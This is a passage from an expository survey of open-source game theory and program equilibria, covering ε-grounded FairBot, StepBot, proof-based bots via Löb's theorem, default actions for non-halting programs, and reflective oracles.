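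An opponent with a time limit causes more trouble. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a forum post that implements these programs in Python, describes BudgetBot, which simulates its opponent and copies the result, like Copy, but defects if the simulation takes longer than one second. It therefore cooperates with FairBot only if the chain of simulations ends in time. Suppose the limit leaves room for ten runs of FairBot. At ε = 0.05, the probability that none of them stops at once is 0.95^10, so BudgetBot defects about 60% of the time. FairBot simulates BudgetBot 95% of the time, so it defects about 57% of the time. At ε = 0.5, the same limit would stop only about one chain in a thousand.

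A reply to the post proposes giving each program a fixed number of computation steps, some of which it can pass on to the programs it simulates. Every chain of simulations then ends after a known amount of work, but a program that can read its budget can detect where it is in the chain. If each player's real program starts with 1,000 steps and simulated ones receive fewer, a program could cooperate whenever it has fewer than 1,000 steps and defect when it has all of them. An opponent that simulated it would see it cooperate, cooperate in return, and lose 3 when it defected in the real match. FairBot's random stopping avoids this because a simulated program starts with the same input and the same chance of stopping as the real one.

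## Three or more players: why random stopping fails and how it is repaired

Two copies of FairBot form a single chain of simulations, which ends with probability 1. With three players, a bot that checks every opponent has to run two programs, and each of those runs two more. For small ε, the simulations multiply faster than random stopping can end them. Cooper and colleagues calculate the probability that such a bot halts, and design a program that simulates any number of opponents and still halts with probability 1.

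### Two simulations at a time

The direct extension of FairBot to three players runs both opponents and cooperates if both cooperate. Here run takes a program and gives it the other two players' programs as input:

```
FairBot3(opponents A and B):
    with probability ε: output C and stop
    a = run(A)
    b = run(B)
    if a = C and b = C: output C
    else: output D
```

Suppose all three players submit FairBot3, and every run makes its own random draw. The simulations go 0 deep if the real program stops at once, 1 deep if it starts two simulations that both stop at once, and so on. Let f(t) be the probability that they go at most t deep, so f(0) = ε. For a larger t, the program must either stop at once or start two simulations that each go at most t − 1 deep. The two simulations are independent, so

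f(t) = ε + (1 − ε) f(t − 1)².

For ε = 0.1, the first values are 0.1, then 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.1² = 0.109, then 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.109² ≈ 0.1107. The sequence keeps rising, but it converges to 1/9 ≈ 0.1111.

We can find this limit by looking for values that the recursion leaves unchanged. They satisfy x = ε + (1 − ε)x², which has the solutions x = 1 and x = ε/(1 − ε). If ε is below 1/2, the second solution is smaller than 1, and f(t) can never get past it. Whenever f(t − 1) is at most ε/(1 − ε), f(t) is at most

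ε + ε²/(1 − ε) = ε/(1 − ε).

f(0) = ε is below this bound, so all later values are too. The probability of halting is therefore ε/(1 − ε), which is 1/9 at ε = 0.1. The three real programs draw independently, so the probability that all three halt is 1/729. Under the rule that leaves payoffs undefined unless programs halt almost surely, these programs have no payoffs and cannot form an equilibrium.

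### Running forever and running too long

At ε = 1/2, the two solutions coincide at 1, so FairBot3 halts almost surely, but its average running time is infinite. The real program starts 2(1 − ε) simulations on average, and so does each simulation, so the average number at depth k is (2(1 − ε))^k. At ε = 1/2 this is 1 at every depth, and the sum over all depths is infinite. Half of all real programs stop at once, but about 2% go more than 100 levels deep, and these rare long runs are large enough to make the average infinite.

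The same distinction applies to any bot whose runs each start a random number of simulations. Let m be the average number of simulations a run starts directly.

- If m is greater than 1, the bot runs forever with positive probability.
- If m is exactly 1, the average running time is infinite. The bot still halts almost surely, unless every run starts exactly one simulation, as Copy does.
- If m is less than 1, the bot halts almost surely after 1/(1 − m) runs on average.

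Cooper and colleagues prove the case m > 1 by writing the recursion as f(t) = g(f(t − 1)), where g(x) is the sum over all k of the probability of starting k simulations times x^k. The slope of g at x = 1 is m. If m > 1, g(x) lies below x just to the left of 1, so f(t) converges to a limit below 1.

When each of n players simulates all the others with probability 1 − ε, each call starts an average of m = (n − 1)(1 − ε) simulations. The bot halts almost surely only if ε is at least 1/2 for three players, 2/3 for four and 0.9 for eleven.

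Such large values of ε make a bot too lenient. Cooper and colleagues describe a three-player prisoner's dilemma in which a player who cooperates gives 1 to everyone, including themselves, and a player who defects keeps 2. Everyone gets 3 if all cooperate and 2 if all defect. Suppose player 1 always defects against two copies of FairBot3. Each copy cooperates only when it stops immediately, which happens with probability ε, so player 1 gets 2 + 2ε on average.

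| ε | Simulations started per run (m) | FairBot3 halts against its copies | Average number of runs | Constant defector gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 11% | infinite | 2.2 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 67% | infinite | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 100% | infinite | 3 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 100% | 5 | 3.2 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 100% | 2 | 3.5 |

FairBot3 deters defection only if ε is at most 1/2, and it halts almost surely only if ε is at least 1/2. So ε must be exactly 1/2, and at that value the average running time is infinite.

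### Simulating one opponent at random

A bot can keep m below 1 by simulating only one of its opponents. With probability ε it cooperates. Otherwise it picks one of the other two players at random, simulates that player's program and copies its action. The simulations then form a single chain again, with 1/ε runs on average.

This works in the three-player prisoner's dilemma. Suppose player 1 switches to a program that defects with probability q, and let p be the probability that each of the others defects. Player 2 simulates player 1 with probability (1 − ε)/2, and simulates player 3, who defects with probability p, equally often. So

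p = (1 − ε)/2 · q + (1 − ε)/2 · p, which gives p = q(1 − ε)/(1 + ε).

If player 1 defects with probability q and each of the other two players defects with probability p in response, player 1 gains q and loses 2p, because each opponent who defects gives player 1 one unit less. Player 1 does not gain by defecting as long as ε is at most 1/3. At ε = 0.1, a player who always defects faces opponents who defect 82% of the time, and gets about 2.36 instead of 3. The players could also simulate one another in a ring, with player 1 simulating player 2, player 2 simulating player 3 and player 3 simulating player 1.

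Both arrangements work because a defection leads to everyone being punished, so nobody needs to find out who defected first. Cooper and colleagues construct a game in which it matters who defected. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives every player 3, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. Player 1 can do nothing, or fine player 2 or 3, which moves 3 from the fined player to the other of the two. This choice does not affect player 1's own payoff.

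| Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 1 | Payoffs of players 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | cooperates | does nothing | 6, 6, 6 |
| defects | cooperates | does nothing | 3, 11, 3 |
| defects | cooperates | fines player 2 | 3, 8, 6 |
| defects | defects | does nothing | 0, 8, 8 |
| defects | defects | fines player 2 | 0, 5, 11 |

Player 2 gains 5 by defecting. A fine and a defection by player 3 each lower player 2's payoff by only 3, so both are needed to make the deviation unprofitable. The same holds for player 3.

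Suppose players 2 and 3 simulate each other and copy what they find, while player 1 simulates one of them at random and fines that player if the simulation defects. If ε is close to 0 and player 2 always defects, player 3 defects too, so player 1 finds a defection whichever program it simulates. Player 2 gets 5 when player 1 fines it and 11 when player 1 fines player 3. Each happens half the time, so player 2 averages 8, more than the 6 it would get by cooperating.

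Player 1 could simulate only player 2, but player 3 can exploit this. If player 3 defects, player 2 copies the defection. Player 1 sees only player 2 defecting and fines player 2, so player 3 ends up with a payoff of 11.

No other choice of simulation probabilities deters both players. To deter player 2, player 1's probability of simulating player 2 must exceed that of simulating player 3 by at least 2/3, and deterring player 3 requires the reverse. Fining the player whom player 1 did not simulate fails for similar reasons. A single simulated action does not reveal whether the player defected first or was responding to a defection, so player 1 needs a record of who defected first.

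### Drawing a time step

Cooper and colleagues obtain this record by making each program settle at the start how deep its simulations will go. All programs receive the same endless sequence r of random numbers between 0 and 1. Call a program of this kind StepBot, and count positions in r from 0:

```
StepBot(programs, r):
    T = position of the first number in r that is below ε
    for t = 1 to T:
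        for each player j:
            a[j, t] = run(program j, r from position T + 1 − t onwards)
    output the policy's action after the history a
```

T is the program's time step. If the first number in r is below ε, T is 0 and the program plays its opening action without simulating any player. Otherwise it runs every player's program, including its own, on shortened copies of r. A shortened copy starts closer to the first number below ε, so the simulated programs are at earlier time steps. Their outputs form the history of an imaginary repeated game, and the policy uses this history to choose the next round's action.

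If ε = 0.1 and r begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04, 0.81, the first number below 0.1 is 0.04. It is at position 2, counting from 0, so T = 2.

1. For t = 1, each real program runs all three programs on the sequence starting at 0.04. They find T = 0 and play their opening actions.
2. For t = 2, each real program runs all three on the sequence starting at 0.35. They find T = 1, so they run all three programs on the sequence starting at 0.04, get the opening actions and respond to them.
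3. Each real program now has the actions of two rounds, and outputs its action for the third.

This solves the game with fines. Let player 1's policy be to do nothing until somebody defects, and then to fine whoever defected first. Players 2 and 3 cooperate until somebody defects, and defect from then on. If player 2 submits a program that always defects, the trace becomes:

| Round | Sequence starts at | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
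|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (simulated) | 0.04 | does nothing | defects | cooperates |
| 2 (simulated) | 0.35 | fines player 2 | defects | defects |
| 3 (real) | 0.62 | fines player 2 | defects | defects |

Player 3 also defects in round 2, but the history shows that player 2 defected first, so player 1 fines player 2, who gets 5. The others have no history to respond to only when T = 0, and then player 2 gets 11. Player 2's average payoff is 5 + 6ε, which is below 6 if ε is less than 1/6.

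Player 2 could instead defect only when T is at least, say, 5. If T is exactly 5, the others miss this defection and player 2 gains 5. If T is larger, they find it in the history and player 2 loses 1. Given that T is at least 5, the chance that it is exactly 5 is ε, so the threshold for ε is again 1/6.

Player 2 cannot defect only in the real match, because a simulated program cannot detect that it is being simulated. Dropping numbers from the front of a random sequence leaves the rest as random as before, so a program can work out how many rounds came before its own but not how many follow. The step budgets in the previous section failed on this point, because a program with a full budget could infer that it was in the real match.

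The programs also have private random numbers, which the simulations cannot reproduce. If a simulated program reads its private numbers, StepBot records a special symbol instead of the action, and the policy can treat this as a deviation. Ideally, StepBot would record the symbol only when the private numbers affect the output, but no procedure can decide this for every program, for much the same reason that none can solve the halting problem.

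### When the programs halt

Cooper and colleagues prove that any number of StepBots halt almost surely against one another, even with different policies and different values of ε, as long as every ε is positive.

Suppose the three values are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. With probability 1, r contains a number below 0.1. Each program stops its own search at the first such number or earlier, so it never passes on a sequence that starts after that number. But it always drops at least one number from the front, so each level of simulation starts closer to the first number below 0.1. A program whose sequence begins with that number acts at once. If the number is at position 7, the simulations go at most 7 deep.

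FairBot3 has no such limit because every branch makes its own draws and has to stop by its own luck. In StepBot, a single small number stops all the branches. (The proof treats the comparison of a random number with ε as one step. A computer that reads the endless digits of both numbers one at a time may need arbitrarily long to tell which is larger.)

One player may also submit a program of a different kind. It still halts almost surely against StepBots, and they against it, if it meets these conditions:

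- It never runs itself against the same opponents.
- When it runs the other players' programs against their actual opponents, it passes on r with at most c numbers missing from the front, where c is a fixed number that may be 0.
- It starts only finitely many such runs.
- It halts whenever those runs halt.

A technical condition also forbids it from seeking out sequences with probability 0. Copy meets all these conditions in a two-player game. It runs its opponent once, can pass on r unchanged, and halts when that run halts. Loop fails the requirement to halt once its simulations have halted, and so does Threat, which loops after a simulation that ends in defection.

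The limit c keeps the simulations from going on forever. Suppose c is 2 and ε = 0.1. Any three given numbers in r are all below ε with probability 1/1000, so r eventually contains three such numbers in a row. If the outside program's sequence starts there, it can drop at most two numbers, so the StepBots it runs still receive a sequence that begins with a number below ε, and they act at once. Without a limit, the program could always skip to the next number above ε. The StepBots would then always simulate, which would run the skipping program again, and the regress would never end.

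StepBots also halt output independently, the condition from an earlier section that excludes threats to loop.

### Running time and stored results

Again, halting almost surely does not guarantee a short running time. In the trace above, each real program starts three runs for round 1 and three for round 2, and each round-2 run starts three more for round 1. This makes 16 runs, including the real program. In general, a three-player StepBot at time step T needs 4^T runs.

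At ε = 0.1, T is 9 on average, and a program at step 9 needs 262,144 runs. T reaches 20 in about 12% of matches, which takes more than a trillion runs. In those matches, Fortnow's suggested discount would reduce each player's payoff by at least two thirds, even if each run took only one computation step. Cooper and colleagues prove that the average running time is infinite whenever at least two of the programs have an ε below 1/2.

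Nearly all of this work is repetition. In the trace, each of the three programs at time step 1 runs the same three programs on the same sequence, starting at 0.04, and gets the same results as the real program did. A program can instead store each result and reuse it, a technique called memoization. It then needs only three simulations for each round of the history, one for each player, which makes 3T at time step T. That is 27 at T = 9, instead of more than 262,000, and 60 at T = 20.

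With stored results, the average running time is finite and grows at most like a power of 1/ε, where ε is the smallest value among the programs, provided the policy takes at most polynomial time in the length of the history. Stored results would not fix FairBot3 in the same way, because each run makes fresh random draws, so two runs of the same program can give different results.

### What shared randomness adds

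Cooper and colleagues also consider programs that share no random numbers. Each player's program then draws its time step from its own sequence and passes shortened copies of that sequence to all the programs it runs. The halting and running-time results carry over, because a single small number still ends every branch of the simulations that one program starts. The game with fines also keeps its cooperative equilibrium for ε below 1/6.

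With a shared sequence, StepBots can support every combination of payoffs that the players can reach by coordinating their actions and that gives each player strictly more than their minimax payoff. Without one, the programs are at different time steps in the real match and may fail to detect each other's deviations. In some games, no simulationist program can reach all the payoffs in Tennenholtz's folk theorem without a shared sequence.

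The players could create the shared sequence themselves. As in Fortnow's equilibrium, each player would write a random string into their program, and the programs would generate the sequence from the XOR of the strings. But a finite string can produce only finitely many sequences, so there is a largest possible time step. A program at that step could infer that it was not in a simulation, and defect. Cooper and colleagues hope that long strings would make this step too hard to find and the gain from exploiting it negligible, but they leave the question open.

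### Shared devices

The StepBots pass the random numbers along themselves. Two other designs hand this job to a device outside the programs.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies players with private information. In one example, a country on the verge of war could prove the strength of its army by admitting inspectors, but the inspectors would also discover its weak point. The country would like to disclose this information only if the other country will not exploit it. The paper's program therefore makes two decisions, whether to disclose and how to act, and both depend on what the other programs do in simulation.

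The repair makes the simulations stop together by adding a signal that reads the call stack, the computer's list of runs in progress. The signal draws one random number for each depth and gives every program at that depth the same two numbers, the one for that depth and the one for the next. It does not reveal the depth, so a program cannot tell whether it is in a simulation. When both numbers are below ε, the programs at that depth all disclose and cooperate without simulating further. At ε = 0.1, any given pair has a 1% chance of both being below ε, so this happens eventually.

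A program that deviates could still make the others run forever. To prevent this, when the number for the next depth is below ε, the bot runs truncated versions of the other players' disclosure programs, which stop as soon as they call another program. As a result, the bot occasionally punishes a program that would have cooperated. DiGiovanni and Clifton also restrict deviations to programs that halt whenever the programs they call halt, which excludes Loop and Threat.

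Their equilibrium is approximate. A player can gain at most u · (1/(1 − ε)² − 1) by deviating, where u is the highest payoff in the game. This is about 11% of u at ε = 0.05 and 2% at ε = 0.01. Cooper and colleagues also note that programs in this setting observe the others' randomisation probabilities directly. One simulation of each opponent is then enough, and the program needs only two responses, playing the agreed strategy or punishing. StepBot observes single actions, so it needs the longer history.

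Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, let a device simulate all the players at once. Before the agents act, the device runs the whole interaction, in which the simulated agents have access to the same device. Each time, there is a small chance that it refuses:

```
JointHistory(agents, p):
    with probability 1 − p: history = empty
    otherwise: history = JointHistory(agents, p)
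    every agent chooses an action after seeing history
    return history with these actions added
```

The last actions in the history are the real ones and determine the payoffs. Each level starts at most one joint simulation, however many players there are, so m equals p, which is below 1. If the device blocks the simulation 1% of the time, the history has 100 rounds on average.

The device has to be recursive. If there is only one simulation and its agents see nothing beforehand, agents who are shown a simulation can conclude that they are real and defect. With the recursive device, agents can count the simulations below them but cannot tell whether anyone is simulating them, as with StepBot. Kovarik and colleagues prove that every combination of strategies earns the same expected payoffs as in an infinitely repeated game with discount factor p. The folk theorem for repeated games therefore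 carries over, including its unequal deals. For example, one agent could demand to defect while the other cooperates whenever the number of simulations is divisible by 10. With the payoffs of the two-player prisoner's dilemma and p = 0.99, the other agent would get about 2.7 instead of 3, and would accept because refusing would leave it with close to 1.

| | Cooper and colleagues | DiGiovanni and Clifton | Kovarik and colleagues |
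|---|---|---|---|
| What ends the simulations | a small number in the sequence that programs pass on | two small numbers in a row from a signal that reads the call stack | the device refuses to simulate |
| What one level starts | every program, at each earlier time step | the other players' programs | one joint simulation |
| What a player's program observes | the whole history | the others' decisions one level down | the whole history |
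| Equilibrium | exact | approximate | exact |

Cooper and colleagues describe their own programs as, very roughly, a decentralised version of the joint simulation device. The device runs the simulations and ends the recursion, so it leaves less to the agents. But the model assumes that each agent acts once the simulation below it has finished, because a strategy assigns probabilities to actions after every history. If one agent were a program like Loop, the deepest simulation would never finish and every agent above it would wait forever. The designer would then need a rule for programs that never halt, just as in an ordinary program game.

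## Proof search and default actions: answers without running the opponent

FairBot and StepBot run their opponent to find out what it does, so they get stuck when the opponent never halts. A program can instead try to prove from the opponent's code what the opponent will do. Two programs of this kind can cooperate without random stopping, and they halt against every opponent if they limit the length of the proofs they search for. Alternatively, the game's designer can leave the programs unchanged and assign a default action to any program that never halts.

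### The proof-based Fair Bot

Barasz and colleagues describe a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates. They call it FairBot. To keep it apart from the ε-grounded FairBot, call it ProofBot:

```
ProofBot(opponent):
    if Peano arithmetic proves "run(opponent, ProofBot) = C": output C
    else: output D
```

Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Since we can encode programs and their computations as numbers, its theorems include statements about what a program outputs on a given input.

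ProofBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects, because cooperating would require a proof of a false statement. It cooperates with a program that always cooperates, however that program is written.

When two ProofBots meet, both cooperate, even though each must first find a proof about the other. This looks like another infinite regress, in which neither program makes the first move, so both searches fail and both programs defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what happens, and none of them at first gave the right answer for a valid reason.

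### Löb's theorem

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. By this theorem, if Peano arithmetic proves "if P is provable, then P is true", then it also proves P. Let P be the statement that both ProofBots cooperate.

1. Suppose P is provable. Then each program's search finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and P is true.
2. This argument uses only the programs' code, so Peano arithmetic can carry it out. It therefore proves "if P is provable, then P is true".
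3. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves P.
4. Both searches find this proof, and both programs output C.

The theorem is surprising because "if P is provable, then P is true" sounds harmless for any P. Critch illustrates this with the unsolved Riemann hypothesis. Suppose the hypothesis is false. If Peano arithmetic could prove "if the hypothesis is provable, then it is true", it would also prove the hypothesis, which is false.

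Löb's theorem has a short proof. Assume that Peano arithmetic proves "if P is provable, then P".

1. Write a sentence S that says "if S is provable, then P". Such a sentence exists by the same trick that lets a program contain its own text.
2. If S is provable, then so is the statement that S is provable, because Peano arithmetic can check the proof. Together with S, this statement gives P. So if S is provable, P is provable too.
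3. By assumption, P is true if it is provable. Hence, if S is provable, then P.
4. Step 3 has arrived at S itself. All of this reasoning works inside Peano arithmetic, so S is provable.
5. By step 3 again, P follows.

Mutual defection looks as consistent as mutual cooperation, and only the form of ProofBot's test rules it out. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld points out that the argument doesn't depend on the labels C and D. If a program defects when it can prove that its opponent defects, and cooperates otherwise, two copies of it will both defect. They play the action that requires a proof, much as FairBot's first line determines how two FairBots act.

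Two ProofBots don't need identical source code to cooperate. They still cooperate if they are written in different programming languages, and in many cases even if they search for proofs from different axioms.

### When there is no proof to find

No program can run the code above exactly as written. A program can list all proofs one by one and stop when it finds the right one, but if there isn't one, it searches forever and never reaches the line "else: output D". Against a program that always defects, ProofBot would never halt.

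Barasz and colleagues avoid this by using formulas of arithmetic instead of programs. Each player's formula has a blank for the code of the opponent's formula. The player cooperates if the completed formula is true and defects if it is false. As with Peters and Szentes' contracts, the formula has a truth value even if no computation can find it.

If we run the endless search as a real program, the result depends on the rule for looping:

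- Under Fortnow's rule, two such programs are not in equilibrium. A player who switches to always defecting makes the other program search forever, and gets 4 instead of 3.
- If payoffs are undefined when a program doesn't halt, the two programs are in equilibrium, but only because that deviation doesn't count. The pair fails Cooper and colleagues' test for looping threats, since replacing one program with a defector stops the other from halting.
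- If looping counts as defecting, the endless search does exactly what the last line of ProofBot asks for.

### A limit on the length of proofs

Critch's version, ProofBot_k, instead checks only proofs of at most k characters and defects if none of them shows that the opponent cooperates. There are finitely many texts of that length, so the program halts against every opponent, including Loop and Threat. It defects against both because neither ever outputs C. Under Fortnow's rule, its owner therefore does as well in these matches as a constant defector's owner, before the discount for running time, and much better than the ε-grounded FairBot's owner.

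Löb's theorem no longer applies directly when proofs are limited to k characters, because the proof of cooperation must fit within that limit and must itself refer to proofs of limited length. Critch shows that this is possible when k is large enough. The proof has to include the number k, but writing k takes only about log k digits. Raising k from a thousand to a million lengthens the written number from 10 binary digits to 20. The limit therefore grows much faster than the proof, so the proof eventually fits.

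His bounded version of Löb's theorem concerns a statement p(k) that depends on k. Suppose the axioms prove, for every k, that p(k) is true if it has a proof of at most f(k) characters, where f grows sufficiently faster than the logarithm of k. Then p(k) is provable for every k above some threshold. If p(k) is "ProofBot_k cooperates with ProofBot_k", the theorem implies that two copies of ProofBot_k cooperate when k is large enough.

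The programs can cooperate even if their limits and code differ. Critch calls a program fair if it cooperates whenever it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, where the proof can be as long as the program's limit plus an allowance that grows with the length of the opponent's code. For any two families of fair programs, if the allowance grows fast enough, there is a threshold above which any two programs, one from each family, cooperate when both their limits exceed it.

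The theorem shows that a threshold exists but does not give its value. If the limits are too small, both searches fail and both players get 1. Above the threshold, if we ignore running time, two copies are in equilibrium under every rule for looping considered so far. ProofBot_k cooperates only with programs that output C, so no opponent can get 4 from it, and it defects against a player who switches to Loop.

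Running time is a serious drawback, however. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10^17 texts of ten characters, and a program that checked them all would lose almost all of its payoff under Fortnow's suggested discount. A good theorem prover would search more cleverly, but Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that even the versions with a limit might take intractably long to run. Filan mentions that two proof-based programs need only the time it takes to find one proof, whereas the ε-grounded FairBot takes longer as ε shrinks. Oesterheld wonders how many programs one could prove anything about in practice.

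### Pairing the two kinds of Fair Bot

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that ProofBot and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperate with each other. If the axioms prove that FairBot cooperates, ProofBot cooperates. FairBot then also cooperates for certain, since it either does so at once or copies ProofBot. The axioms can therefore prove that if FairBot provably cooperates, it cooperates. By Löb's theorem, they then prove that FairBot cooperates, so both programs cooperate.

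To reason about FairBot's random choice, Oesterheld treats FairBot as a deterministic program that reads an endless string of random bits. For ε = 1/8, the program cooperates at once if the first three bits are all 0 and otherwise runs the opponent. The proof only has to check these two cases. It doesn't use the assumption that ε is positive, so it also covers Copy. A match between Copy and ProofBot_k always halts, because ProofBot_k halts when Copy simulates it. Both cooperate if k is large enough.

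Another program in the same group, by Critch, Dennis and Russell, cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. Showing that two copies cooperate with each other doesn't require Löb's theorem, because each copy has to prove a statement of the form "if X, then X".

The other is Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot, which cooperates if it can prove both that the opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. The second condition makes it exploit unconditional cooperators, which Barasz and colleagues think is clearly right. They compare an unconditional cooperator to a cold virus that could mutate and make its host much sicker, but almost certainly won't. Someone with a cold who would rather stay at home than infect their friends wouldn't go out and spread the virus in return for its not mutating.

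PrudentBot needs stronger axioms for its second test. To prove that ProofBot defects against a constant defector, we must show that no proof of the defector's cooperation exists. That requires knowing that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Kurt Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent, so PrudentBot adds the consistency of Peano arithmetic as an axiom.

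The ε-grounded FairBot fails this test because it cooperates with a constant defector with probability ε. Oesterheld therefore lets PrudentBot accept opponents that provably defect against a constant defector with probability at least θ. For ε up to 2/3 and θ up to 1 − ε, any two of the four programs form an equilibrium in which both cooperate. (One of his intermediate results wrongly excludes θ = 1 − ε, but its proof and the final theorem include it.) At ε = 0.05, a PrudentBot with θ = 0.99 defects against FairBot, and both players get the same payoffs as if it always defected.

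For these results, Oesterheld assumes either that programs always halt or that failing to halt leads to a default outcome, "say, D". He mostly ignores the difference between limited and unlimited proof search. An unlimited search that finds no proof never halts, so under the default it counts as defection. ProofBot can therefore be a real program even if its search is unlimited.

### Looping as defection

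If looping counts as defecting, every match in the prisoner's dilemma has a payoff. But this default applies only to the programs actually playing the match, so a program that simulates Loop still never halts.

When both players submit Copy, neither program halts, so both count as defectors and get 1. As under Fortnow's rule, this is not an equilibrium, because a player who switches to always cooperating gets 3.

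Threat now amounts to a program that always defects, so its victim gains by refusing and the threat fails. In general, looping has the same effect as choosing the default action, so a threat to loop can't be worse for the victim than a threat to play that action.

The ε-grounded FairBot remains in equilibrium for the same values of ε. Suppose the opponent outputs C with probability c, and otherwise defects or loops. FairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)c, as in the earlier calculation, because it counts as defecting when its simulation never halts. Loop's owner therefore gets the same payoff as the owner of a constant defector. We no longer need to limit the comparison to programs that halt almost surely.

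The rule shares two advantages with leaving payoffs undefined: adding a constant to every payoff changes nothing, and programs can use random numbers. But a referee can never safely declare that a program has defaulted, because a program that is still running might later output C.

A default can also help a player escape punishment. Take Fortnow's equilibrium for matching pennies in which player 1, who wants the coins to match, wins only one time in ten. Player 2's program punishes a deviation by simulating the new program and showing the opposite side. Suppose looping counts as showing heads. If player 1 submits Loop, player 2's simulation never ends, so both players show heads and player 1 wins every time. Giving each player a separate default doesn't help, because one of them still wins when both programs loop, and that player can deviate by submitting Loop and escape punishment.

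In the prisoner's dilemma, a default of D avoids this problem because it is also the punishment. Getting the opponent stuck makes it defect.

### Looping as cooperation

If looping counts as cooperating, two copies of Copy both loop and both players get 3. This time, the pair is an equilibrium. Suppose player 2 switches to a program that defects with probability 1 − c and otherwise cooperates or loops. Copy runs the same program, so it also cooperates or loops with probability c. Player 2's expected payoff is

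3c + (1 − c) = 1 + 2c,

which is at most 3.

This is the formula for the ε-grounded FairBot with ε set to 0. Both programs need a starting action to copy. FairBot supplies its own by sometimes cooperating immediately, while Copy uses the default action set by the rules of the game. Copy's owner therefore loses nothing to defectors, who get 1 against Copy and 1 + 3ε against FairBot. However, FairBot cooperates with its own copies under every rule for programs that never halt, so its programmer doesn't have to rely on the designer's choice of default.

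The table compares the two defaults, with ε between 0 and 2/3:

| Programs | Looping counts as defecting | Looping counts as cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Copy and Copy | 1, 1, not an equilibrium | 3, 3, equilibrium |
| FairBot and FairBot | 3, 3, equilibrium | 3, 3, equilibrium |
| Two ProofBots with unlimited search | 3, 3, equilibrium | 3, 3, not an equilibrium |
| Threat and always cooperate | 4, 0, not an equilibrium | 4, 0, not an equilibrium |

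If cooperation is the default, an unlimited ProofBot cooperates with everyone, because it cooperates when it finds a proof and counts as cooperating when it doesn't. Its opponent can defect and get 4. Having it search for proofs of defection instead doesn't help, because two copies then both defect.

This default also rewards players for making an opponent's program loop. Suppose player 1's program runs its opponent against a constant defector, to see whether it cooperates unconditionally, before choosing a move. Player 2 can submit a program that loops against a constant defector and defects against every other program. Player 1's program then never finishes its test, so it counts as cooperating, and player 2 gets 4 by defecting. If looping counted as defecting, player 2 would get only 1.

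### Reflective oracles

The default cannot be applied inside simulations too, though that would be useful. No instruction run can return D whenever the simulated program never halts, because a program that runs itself and outputs the other action, much like Opposite, would contradict any answer run gave, including the default.

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids this contradiction with random answers. Its reflective oracle, the device behind Taylor's NicerBot, lets a program ask whether some program outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. The oracle answers yes if the probability is greater and no if it is smaller. If the two are equal, it may answer at random. The program being asked about may also use the oracle. For example, a program may ask whether it will itself output 1 with a probability greater than 1/2, and then output 1 only if the answer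 is no. The only consistent way to answer is to toss a fair coin, which makes the program output 1 exactly half the time. The paper proves that an oracle exists that is consistent for all such programs at once.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) extends the definition of a reflective oracle to programs that may not halt. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise loops. When asked whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle must answer yes if p is below 0.3 and no if p is above 0.5, and may answer either way in between. It therefore treats the program as one that always halts, with the missing 0.2 divided between the two outputs in any proportion. This amounts to a default for looping that also applies when other programs predict this one.

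One version of Copy cooperates if the oracle reports that its opponent cooperates with probability greater than 1/2. When two copies of this program play each other, they halt, but they may both cooperate or both defect, depending on the oracle. The fixed threshold also makes the program easy to exploit, since an opponent who cooperates 51% of the time gets 3.49 on average. Drawing the threshold at random for each match solves that problem, because the program then cooperates about as often as its opponent.

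An oracle alone doesn't produce cooperation. Fallenstein and colleagues study agents that use the oracle to predict each other and choose the action with the highest expected payoff. These agents always play a Nash equilibrium of the base game, so they both defect in the prisoner's dilemma.

No computer can be a reflective oracle. Leike and colleagues show that a computer can approximate one with a series of guesses that converge on the right answers, though we never know when a guess is close enough. All players must also consult the same oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses a reflective oracle to give players consistent beliefs about each other in repeated games, and describes the oracle as selecting a commonly known fixed point. For two copies of Copy, the oracle selects either mutual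 cooperation or mutual defection, as a default action does.

### Coherent outcomes

Another way to avoid endless computation is not to run the programs at all. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013) let each player state conditions for each action, which may refer to the other players' simultaneous actions. An outcome is coherent if each player's own conditions justify that player's action.

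As the first section noted, two players who copy each other have two coherent outcomes, and a copier facing a player who does the opposite has none. There can also be three. Suppose player 1 cooperates if and only if both cooperate, and player 2 defects if and only if both defect. Then every outcome is coherent except the one in which only player 1 cooperates.

If the conditions never refer to each other in a circle, for example because players respond only to earlier moves, exactly one coherent outcome exists. Otherwise, checking a proposed outcome is still quick, but deciding whether a coherent outcome exists is NP-complete in general, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly.

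Van der Hoek and colleagues don't think it is a problem that a combination of programs can have several coherent outcomes or none, since a game can also have several Nash equilibria or none. But a program game needs one payoff for each player and each combination of programs, so a designer would still need a rule for these cases.

Barasz and colleagues show that if each player's condition refers to the other's action only through what is provable, exactly one outcome is consistent with both conditions, and an algorithm can compute it. For example, suppose ProofBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates, plays a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent defects, and defects otherwise. If ProofBot cooperated, there would be a proof that the other program cooperates, so the other program would cooperate. That requires a proof that ProofBot defects,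 so ProofBot would defect. ProofBot therefore cannot cooperate and must defect.

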